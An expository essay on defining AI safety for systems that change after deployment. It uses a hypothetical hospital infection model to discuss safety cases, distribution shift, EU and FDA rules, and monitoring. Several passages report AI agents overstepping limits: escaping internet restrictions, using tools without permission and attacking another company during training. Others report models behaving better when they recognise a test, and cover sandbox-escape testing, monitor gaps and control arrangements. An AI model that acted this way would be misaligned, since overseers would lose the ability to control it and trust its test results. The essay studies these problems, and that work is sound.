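# Defining AI safety when the system and its environment change

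## What "safe" means and what can change after deployment

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of its practical work is testing. A developer examines a system, finds its behaviour acceptable and releases it. That finding applies to the version tested and the conditions of the test, and both can change. Diseases spread, suppliers ship new software, the people in charge change what they want, and a model that learns from its users gradually changes too. Researchers have proposed several definitions of safety that try to account for such changes, and the definitions differ on what has to stay the same for a system to remain safe. Comparing them requires a few terms, most of them from safety engineering.

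### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC use "tolerable" and "acceptable" interchangeably, and they say the acceptable level of risk depends on the context and on society's current values. Some risk always remains, but the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from every hazard. ISO/IEC call this a misunderstanding and advise drafters to avoid the adjective where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

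Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies this definition to AI almost unchanged, defining AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. But Habli doubts that anyone can simply calculate the risk. The estimate depends on factors that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data and the habits of users, and the people a system affects need a say in which risks are acceptable.

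A narrower sense of "hazard" is more useful for systems that change. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in such a state. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind, which the plant's engineers cannot control, and on how near the city is, which they may not be able to choose. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep the word "unsafe" out of hazard descriptions. They prefer "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" to "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" because it gives engineers something definite to prevent.

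### A hospital with a limit

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI model to flag patients who may have a dangerous infection. The model reads each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and notes, and a doctor visits each patient it flags. The harm the hospital wants to prevent is late treatment of an infected patient, and the hazard is an infected patient on the ward whom the model hasn't flagged. The hospital sets a limit of 25 missed cases per 1,000 patients.

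The number of misses depends on the share of patients who are infected (p) and on the share of infected patients whom the model flags (s, which clinicians call sensitivity):

missed cases per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × p × (1 − s)

If one patient in ten is infected and the model flags 80% of them, the hospital misses 20 cases per 1,000 patients and stays within its limit. If an outbreak raises the infected share to 15%, it misses 30 and exceeds the limit, even though the model still flags 80% of infected patients.

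### What a safety claim has to name

The claim that a model is safe can be checked only if it specifies the system, the conditions of use, the period, the harm counted and the limit on that harm.

Defining a system means drawing a boundary between it and its environment, which is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it. Leveson and Thomas treat the boundary as the analyst's decision and recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to where AI researchers usually draw it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. That definition leaves out users, work protocols and staff training. Dobbe argues that such a boundary hides how accidents happen and some of the ways to prevent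 them.

Where the hospital draws the system's boundary also changes how many misses it counts. If the boundary includes only the model and its alert software, every infection without a flag is a miss. If it also includes the nurses, an infection that a nurse spots unaided is no longer a miss, and a staffing cut becomes a change to the system. Either boundary is defensible as long as nobody changes it between running the test and announcing the result. In what follows, the hospital's system is the model with its stored memory, tools and alert software, and the staff, patients and laboratory are part of the environment.

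Whether an action is safe depends on the conditions. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) gives the example of firing a gun away from oneself, which is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that participants in the US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety differently, but agreed that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. General-purpose models are hard to assess this way because, as Habli notes, their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a context. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For the hospital, it seems enough to draw the milder conclusion that the developer can make a claim about the model's outputs in tests, but the hospital has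 to make its own claim about its wards.

A safety claim can easily omit the period it covers. Leveson points out that a medical intervention may work reliably for years until something changes and makes it unsafe. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, include persistence among the features that matter for safety, because a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its specification, meet unfamiliar data or lose a component. Averaging over a long period can also hide a bad month. Suppose the hospital treats the same number of patients every month and misses 10 per 1,000 in eleven of the months and 100 per 1,000 in the twelfth. Its average for the year is 17.5 per 1,000, which is within the limit of 25, even though its rate in the twelfth month was four times the limit.

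A safety claim also depends on which harms it counts. The hospital counts only missed cases, so a model that flagged every patient would have a perfect record. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI tool that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests, as a possible cause, that the pandemic brought in patients unlike those the model had learned from, and adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources. A claim that counted only missed cases would not have registered the problem. Habli observes that debates about AI now extend "harm" to discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions, so two people can disagree about whether the same system is safe because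 they are counting different harms.

Limits on acceptable harm vary at least as widely. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a safety case as a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for a robot maker called RobotCorp, where an AI agent writes product code under human overseers. It puts unacceptable harm at $10 million over the lifetime of the shipped products, whereas the Google DeepMind case from which it derives assumed $1 billion. RobotCorp's case also differs in the harms it counts, which include physical harm in shared workspaces, possibly years after the agent wrote the code. It covers ordinary programming mistakes as well as scheming,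 which is an AI system's covert pursuit of its own aims.

Leveson puts little weight on probabilities and defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Applying this definition still requires a list of those losses. For a model that will always miss some people, it also requires a limit on how many misses are acceptable.

A complete claim for the hospital might be that, for its adult patients and with its present laboratory tests, the current version of the model and its alert software will fail to flag at most 25 infected patients per 1,000 in any month of the coming year. Even this claim will become outdated, because ISO/IEC hold that the tolerable level itself needs review as technology and knowledge improve.

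### Training, deployment and updating

A model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that determine its outputs) until it does well on a body of data or at a task. Deployment follows training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should keep learning. They describe deployment as putting a trained policy to work in its intended environment, where it makes real decisions. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward for what it does.

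Many systems stop learning at deployment. AlphaGo, for example, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a policy that its developers had fixed beforehand. Such a system is frozen, meaning that its weights and stored memory do not change during use. An updating system's weights, memory or tools change as a result of use, and its update rule is the procedure that turns experience into these changes. A language model that writes notes to itself and reads them the next day is an updating system, even if its weights never change.

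### Five sources of change

Behdin and colleagues identify four ways in which the world of a deployed system changes.

Some changes come from the system's own actions. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like, and a ride-hailing algorithm that sends a driver across town changes which matches it can make next. In the hospital, the model's flags lead doctors to start antibiotics sooner, so fewer patients reach the stage of illness that the model was trained to recognise.

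Other changes come from outside, through seasons, ageing hardware or shifting markets. For example, the hospital's laboratory might replace a blood test with one that reads slightly higher. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more sepsis patient than it had in the earlier period and raised seven more false alarms. One more missed patient in 100 is ten more in 1,000, a large share of a limit of 25. But a visible change in practice does not always shift the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports shifts at one hospital when the numbers of two kinds of blood test changed, and none at two other hospitals when they moved to a more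 sensitive version of a third test.

Goals can also change. In reinforcement learning, designers use the reward to specify what they want, and they can revise it while the environment stays the same. The hypothetical hospital runs short of isolation beds and starts to care about unnecessary flags as well as missed cases. The patients and the model have not changed, but the old safety claim no longer covers what the hospital wants to know.

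The fourth source is a situation the system has never encountered. Behdin and colleagues base this on the Big World Hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than anything a system inside it can represent, so finite training always leaves something out. The dangerous cases are rare, very harmful events that a system treats as impossible. For example, a patient arrives at the hospital with a fungal infection that appears nowhere in the training data. The fungus may have been around all along, but the model now has to deal with it for the first time.

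These categories overlap. Behdin and colleagues mention changes of regulation under both outside changes and changing goals, which is reasonable because a new rule alters both the system's surroundings and what its owners want from it. The list is more useful for finding possible changes than for classifying them.

It also omits a fifth source of change, the system itself. Behdin and colleagues treat such change mostly as a way for a system to keep up with everything else. But a safety claim is about a particular system, and it may no longer apply if the weights, memory or tools change. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish changes made from outside, as when an operator adjusts parameters or replaces code, from changes a system makes to itself. They warn that a late modification of either kind may void all the work of validation. Systems that modify themselves range from those that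 adjust learned weights by a fixed algorithm to those that can rewrite any part of their own code. Lee and colleagues add a more recent problem: many applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. So a system can change even when its operator changes nothing, because a supplier has replaced the model. In the hospital example, the model keeps a record of which flags doctors dismissed, and after some months it flags fewer elderly patients.

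*AEGIS* (2026), a scheme for governing medical AI that keeps updating, holds such changes to a minimum standard. Its developers assessed a sepsis model in eleven rounds on a fixed set of 4,067 patients, with a rule to reject any version whose sensitivity fell below 0.65. Meeting that minimum does not guarantee meeting the hospital's limit of 25 missed infections per 1,000 patients. Where one patient in ten is infected, a model with a sensitivity of 0.65 misses 35 per 1,000, and it would stay within the limit only where fewer than about 72 patients in 1,000 are infected. A fixed test set also cannot reveal an outbreak, and AEGIS computes a separate score for drift in the data at each round.

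The definitions of safety to be compared are these:

- A system is safe if its risk of causing harm stays below a stated limit under stated operating conditions.
- A system is safe if its performance stays above a stated level when the data it meets differ, within a stated range, from the data of its training and testing.
- A system is safe if people can still change its behaviour with a limited amount of correction, and the corrections carry over to cases they did not correct.
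- A system is safe if it and its environment go on fitting each other, so that stated critical quantities stay within their limits over time.
- A system is safe if what it pursues continues to match what people want while their wants change.

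## Safety as acceptable risk under stated operating conditions

Safety engineers call a system safe when its risk stays below an agreed limit, and their wording differs little between industries. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, both define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO/IEC Guide 51 used "unacceptable risk" in its 1999 edition and changed this to risk that is "not tolerable" in 2014. None of these documents sets one limit for all products.

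Engineers tie the limit on acceptable risk to stated operating conditions because nobody can test a product under all conditions. The car industry calls these conditions the operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives limits on geography, time of day and road features as examples. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars are acceptably safe in one city, in daylight and without snow, and make no claim about other conditions.

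The hospital with the infection model can work out one of its operating conditions from its limit of 25 missed cases per 1,000 patients. At a sensitivity of 80%, the model misses 20% of infected patients, so it reaches the limit when 12.5% of patients are infected (1,000 × 0.125 × 0.2 = 25). The hospital therefore has to restrict its claim to months when the infected share is at most 12.5%. This condition is harder to check than "adults only", because the hospital learns how many patients were infected only after it has diagnosed them.

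### From evidence to a claim

To defend such a claim, a developer writes a safety case, a practice already used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued that safety cases could also help govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), whether companies regulate themselves or governments regulate them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the debate about this use as still new.

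The main claim in the hospital's safety case might be that the model will miss at most 25 infected patients per 1,000 in any month when no more than 11% of patients are infected. The hospital has set this condition a little below 12.5% to leave a margin, and no month in five years of ward records exceeded 11%, which is evidence that the wards normally meet it. The main claim depends on a smaller one, that the model flags at least 80% of infected patients. The evidence for this is a test in which the model flagged 820 of 1,000 infected patients from the same wards. If 110 of every 1,000 patients are infected and the model misses a fifth of them, it misses 22, which is within the limit of 25. The hospital also has to write down its assumptions, such as that next year's patients will resemble those in the test.

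A reviewer can challenge any part of this. A result of 820 out of 1,000 is compatible with a true sensitivity of just under 80%. That would mean about 23 misses, and the claim would still hold. If the hospital had tested only 100 infected patients and the model had flagged 82 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 74%, and the misses could reach 29. The reviewer might also ask whether those five years included an epidemic. Habli sees such scrutiny as the point of a safety case. Freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, so developers should state how confident they are and let others check whether their assumptions hold, for whom and under what conditions.

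*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* points out that people writing a safety case may reason towards the answer they want, because their task is to argue that the system is safe. The article also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Writing them made him notice that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a service with 100,000 uses a month would have ten failures a month on average.

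### How broad "AI safety" should be

The hospital counts only one kind of harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a far wider definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. On this view, work on bias, privacy and misinformation belongs to the field as fully as work on AI-assisted terrorism. They suspect that many researchers would agree if asked but do not apply the definition in practice. They regret that researchers and organisations often describe AI safety as being about catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering.

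They base their argument on which concept of AI safety would be best to have. The borders of a discipline affect what researchers read, where funding goes and whom policymakers treat as experts. They say a broad concept would lead people to judge each attempt to reduce harm on its merits, and bring researchers who study social harms into political discussions that specialists in catastrophic risk now dominate.

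Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broad field, but one built on safety engineering. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches that ended in November 2023, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. Noise and outliers in data were the most common, and data whose distribution changes over time came second from last. The review left out most preprints and all discussion on internet forums, so these rankings are a poor guide to what the field works on now. They do show that many researchers worked on ordinary engineering problems under the heading of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that presenting the field as a response to existential risk will drive these researchers away and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures altogether.

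OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy, focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the threshold this high to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. That seems a sensible reason for having a separate policy on catastrophes, but not for reserving the word "safety" for them, since the hospital could miss infections for years without coming near the threshold.

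Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, whereas the engineers define a property of a system, so one can accept both definitions. The definitions differ over which harms count. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are infected, 40 of them elderly, and that the model misses 15 of the elderly patients and 5 of the others. Its 20 misses are within the limit, but it has missed 37.5% of the infected elderly patients and about 8% of the younger ones. Research on that disparity is AI safety research under the Safety Conception. Under the engineering definition, the disparity affects whether the model counts as safe only if the hospital has set a limit for each age group. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", covering many kinds of harm and using established engineering methods to control them. In practice, whoever adds a harm also has to find a way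 to measure it and agree on a limit. That is feasible for missed infections in the elderly and much harder for damage to democratic institutions.

### Drawing a boundary around a capable agent

Even with an agreed list of harms, it may be difficult to say what a safety claim covers. Long (2026) raises this objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. As he describes it, safety assurance starts with the system boundary, which designers usually draw around whatever they control. If they draw it too small, nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too large, they have to answer for risks they cannot influence.

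They then argue that using the system poses no unacceptable risk of harm. This argument usually covers only the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system was designed for, and not contrived situations outside it. It also usually deals with intended use more than with attacks. Long argues that applying this procedure to advanced AI immediately raises hard scientific problems, so it is unclear how to use the methods or whether they work. He says these are the problems of agent foundations, a branch of theoretical research that studies questions such as what an agent is and where the boundary lies between it and its surroundings. If he is right, developers who take an engineering approach will still have to deal with this theory.

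An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often with software tools. "Agentic AI governance", an opinion piece for lawyers in *Solicitors Journal*, lists an agent's components besides its model: an objective, prompts, memory, data, tools, credentials, connections to other software and sometimes other agents. Changing any of these may change the risk even if the model stays the same. Some components appear only while the agent is working. If an agent writes a program and leaves it running on someone else's server, the program is outside the designer's control, which would make it part of the environment. But the designer's system made the program, and a system boundary that excludes it would be too small by Long's test.

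A capable agent can also change its operating conditions by acting. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting on two cases from September 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model sometimes used outside tools and services without asking, even where that might be unsafe. A developer could claim that an agent is safe as long as it stays inside its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. But whether it stays there depends partly on the agent, so the claim assumes some of what the safety case was supposed to establish. A rule against driving in snow avoids this problem because the car can't affect the weather.

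Tests may also differ from real use in ways that no list of tasks or users captures. Solicitors Journal cites simulated experiments by Anthropic, another AI developer, in which models behaved less harmfully when they described the scenario as an evaluation than when they treated it as real. The experiments do not show that models routinely do this, but a developer relying on test results needs evidence that the model behaves the same way when it does not treat the situation as a test.

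The procedure is still useful for some agents. A hospital can draw the boundary without any theory of agency if it gives its model a fixed list of tools, no internet access and no power to act without a doctor. Long's argument is stronger for agents with more freedom to choose their own tools and methods, and that freedom is much of what makes the most capable agents valuable.

### Monitoring the conditions and withdrawing the claim

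An engineer can reply that nobody has to foresee everything, as long as someone states the operating conditions, monitors them and withdraws the safety claim when they no longer hold. Long himself says that assurance continues until the designer takes the system out of service. Under SAE J3016, for example, a car that can drive itself without human backup must be able to reach a low-risk state, such as by stopping, when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Habli's second version of his definition, "protection from unacceptable risk of harm", has the same emphasis, and he says that this protection often comes from constant technical and social adjustment.

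The reply works well for an ordinary outbreak. Suppose the hospital's model flags 80% of infected patients and mistakenly flags 10% of uninfected ones. In a normal month, with 100 infected patients per 1,000, it raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, 170 in all. If the infected share rises to 15%, it raises 120 correct flags and 85 false ones, 205 in all. The hospital notices the increase, suspends its claim and has nurses check every patient until the outbreak ends.

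Withdrawing such a claim requires a monitor that suits the system and a person with the authority to act. AI developers have had trouble with both. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who studied a generic developer assembled from public information about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a developer switches to a new model, the monitor's rules are still based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Staff may also discard monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and exceptions to permissions accumulate. At the time, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrived around half an hour late. The researchers found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an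 audit was complete, but found none in the public record that could reverse the approval.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common yardsticks. It also warned that people might struggle to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its designers had built it to follow human intentions. OpenAI thereby concedes part of Long's point, because the engineer's reply fails if the people watching the system cannot interpret what they see.

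### How the law treats changes after approval

Regulators face the same difficulty when they approve a product that will change. Requiring a new approval for every update would delay useful corrections, but if no update needed one, the product would soon differ from the one that was approved. The European Union and the United States both address this by letting manufacturers get some changes approved in advance.

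The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

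These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls its version a predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

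Suppose the hospital's laboratory adopts a blood test that reads slightly higher than the old one, and the supplier of the infection model retrains it on patients who have had the new test. The supplier had already stated in its EU documentation and its FDA plan that it may retrain the model for a new blood test, and that it will install the new version only if that version flags at least 80% of infected patients and at most 12% of uninfected ones in a fresh evaluation. The new version flags 83% and 11%, so installing it is not a substantial modification in the EU and needs no new submission in the US. If it had flagged only 77% of infected patients, the supplier could not have installed it under either plan and would have had to improve the model or go back to the regulators.

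A permitted update changes the conditions in which the hospital can meet its limit, so the hospital still has to work out the new range. At a sensitivity of 83%, the misses reach 25 per 1,000 when the infected share is about 14.7%, compared with 12.5% before. This update widens the range, but a different one could satisfy a supplier's plan and narrow it. Other changes at the hospital would have the following effects.

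| Change | EU AI Act | US FDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same retraining, without a plan | New assessment if it affects compliance | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Use on children as well as adults | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | Generally a new submission |
| An outbreak, with no change to the model | No modification, but duties to monitor apply | No modification, but duties to report serious harm apply |

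Under the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that retrained the model itself might have to arrange the new assessment.

These rules fit less well when nobody decides to make an update, as when the hospital model learns from dismissed flags and gradually starts to overlook elderly patients. The supplier may have documented that the model adapts to doctors' responses, but probably not that it would have this effect. Whether the supplier determined the change in advance depends on how precisely it described it. A vague description would cover almost anything, so a plan that limits results, for example by setting a minimum sensitivity for each age group, is more useful than one that only specifies a method of learning. Solicitors Journal's complaint that traditional approval "assumes a stable object" is fair for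 a system like this, although both sets of rules allow planned change.

An outbreak triggers neither rule on modifications, but the AI Act deals with it through other duties. Providers must monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and users who have reason to think that a system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. These duties put the engineer's reply into law, and they too depend on someone noticing the risk.

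### Safety cases that developers revise during operation

A safety case can include a plan for its own revision. The developer states which measurements support each claim, keeps collecting them while the system is in use, and revises or withdraws the claim if the measurements change. Engineers call this a dynamic safety case. For the hospital, the monthly infected share would replace the five-year record as evidence, and the hospital would have to repeat the sensitivity test if the blood test changed.

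*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the idea to a system that keeps learning. Developers would train an AI agent through a debate game, in which it must defend its answers against challenges, and would continue the training during deployment to keep it honest. The safety case makes four main claims: the agent has become good at the game during training, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment, and the deployment setting can tolerate some errors. Continued training is therefore part of the evidence for safety, although in most safety cases it could undermine the evidence. The argument will not be compelling until researchers solve several open problems.

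OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends safety cases to training, a stage that conventional approval does not cover. It says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such a run can itself cause harm, as became clear in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

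The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical measures. Developers should review training data, avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that can block a run. They should also test their own sandboxes by having checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from the run in progress, try to break out. This suits a changing system well because it tests the sandbox against the current model, which may be better at breaking out than last month's version. Developers should keep records of what agents did in storage that no one can overwrite.

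Several measures in the guidelines concern the power to stop a training run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a run. The managers in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. These proposals address the gap that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers had found a few months earlier, but only for training. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

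thezvi considers the full list much better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his objections is that developers should record an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would make the evidence more sensitive to change. A model that starts trying to escape has changed in an important way, and a record that contained only successful escapes would not reveal it.

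By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's processes. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how the model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system, so each stage has its own operating conditions and needs its own safety argument.

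Outsiders will examine some of these arguments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers, including the claim that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. He welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

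### A departure that nobody notices

The hospital's monitor detected an ordinary outbreak because the number of flags rose. Suppose instead that the outbreak involves a new strain whose early symptoms look mild. The infected share rises from 10% to 15%, and the model's sensitivity drops from 80% to about 57%. Of every 1,000 patients, the model now correctly flags 85 of the 150 who are infected and mistakenly flags 85 of the 850 who are not.

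| Per 1,000 patients | Normal month | New strain |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 85 |
| False flags | 90 | 85 |
| All flags | 170 | 170 |
| Missed infections | 20 | 65 |

The total number of flags is the same as before. Doctors who check the flagged patients find that 50% of them are infected, up from 47%, so the model appears to have improved slightly. But it misses 65 infected patients per 1,000, more than two and a half times the limit.

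The hospital's safety claim is still true because it covers only months in which the infected share stays at or below 11%, and this month's share is higher. But the patients face an intolerable risk, so the system is unsafe by the ISO/IEC definition. A conditional claim can remain true while the system does serious harm, and anyone who assumes it describes the ward now will be wrong even though they made no mistake in the argument.

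The hospital could have found out by testing patients the model had not flagged. In a normal month, 20 of the 830 unflagged patients are infected (about 2.4%), and with the new strain 65 are (about 7.8%). If the hospital tests 100 unflagged patients at random each month and raises an alarm when six or more are infected, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. It will detect the new strain in about four months out of five, so detection will take 1.25 months on average. The strain causes 40 misses a month above the limit, so there will be about 50 excess misses before the hospital detects it, compared with 480 in a year without the test.

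The safety case should include those 50 patients. A hospital that relies on withdrawing its claim has to count the harm that occurs before it withdraws, and decide whether that harm is acceptable. It would then claim that either the conditions hold and the misses stay within the limit, or the hospital discovers within a stated time that the conditions no longer hold and switches to checking every patient. The hospital can make this more demanding claim because a laboratory can establish who is infected independently of the model. Developers of highly capable agents often have no such test. If an agent can hide what it does or recognise an inspection, a random check may miss the problem for the same reason the monitor missed it.

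## Robustness when the data distribution shifts

A supplier can prevent some of the harm that occurs before a hospital withdraws a safety claim by building a model that keeps working when conditions change. Machine-learning researchers call such a model robust. They call the change a distribution shift, meaning that the data the model receives in use has a different probability distribution from the data used to train or test it. Under this approach, a system is safe if its performance stays above a stated level across a stated set of shifts.

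### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for everything the infection model reads about a patient, and y for whether the patient is infected. The old distribution is p₀ and the new one is p₁. Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same:

- Covariate shift: p₁(x) ≠ p₀(x), but p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x). Different patients arrive, but a patient with given readings is as likely to be infected as before.
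- Label shift: p₁(y) ≠ p₀(y), but p₁(x | y) = p₀(x | y). Infection becomes more or less common, but infected patients look the way they always did, and so do uninfected ones.
- Concept shift: p₁(y | x) ≠ p₀(y | x). The same readings now mean something different.

An outbreak of a familiar disease is label shift. Strictly, it also changes p(y | x), because a fever is more likely to come from the infection when more people have it. So the term "concept shift" is most useful when the disease looks different, as with a new strain, or when doctors change what they count as an infection.

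Covariate shift can push the model past the hospital's limit of 25 missed cases per 1,000 patients even if the disease and the share of patients infected stay the same. In the earlier example, the model missed 15 of 40 infected elderly patients and 5 of 60 infected younger ones, 20 in all. If infection is equally common in both age groups and the elderly share of patients rises from 40% to 80% after a nearby ward closes, the model would miss 30 of 80 infected elderly patients and about 2 of 20 infected younger ones, or 32 per 1,000 patients.

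The hospital could have predicted this from its old test results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda for the field, describes the method, which weights each old case by p₁(x)/p₀(x). Each elderly case counts twice because the elderly share has doubled, and each younger case counts as a third of a case because the younger share has fallen from 60% to 20%. The weighted number of misses is 15 × 2 + 5 × ⅓, or about 32. The estimate becomes unreliable when the old and new patients differ greatly, because a few old cases then represent most of the new ward. The method also assumes that p(y | x) has not changed. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and warn that a system relying on it could fail silently.

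### Accuracy and missed infections

Label shift does not change the model's sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only on infected patients. Nor does it change specificity, the share of uninfected patients the model correctly does not flag, because that is measured only on uninfected patients. The hospital's model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table compares a normal month with a quiet month and with a month in which the disease has changed and sensitivity has fallen to 60%.

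| Per 1,000 patients | 10% infected | 2% infected | 10% infected, disease changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89.8% | 87% |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% | 40% |
| Missed infections | 20 | 4 | 40 |

In the quiet month, accuracy rises slightly because the model is more accurate on uninfected patients than on infected ones, and there are more uninfected patients. Doctors would probably think the model had got worse, since they now visit about seven flagged patients for each infection they find, up from about two, but it misses only 4 infections. When the disease changes, accuracy drops by only two points, which someone monitoring it might dismiss as noise, but the number of missed infections doubles and exceeds the hospital's limit.

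A model that flagged nobody would be more accurate than the real one in all three months. Its accuracy would be 90% when 10% of patients are infected and 98% when 2% are. Judged by accuracy, it would be extremely robust, even though it would miss every infection. In the quiet month it would also meet the hospital's limit, with 20 misses per 1,000 patients. To rule out such a model, a hospital also has to set a minimum sensitivity.

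### A limit on the error after a shift

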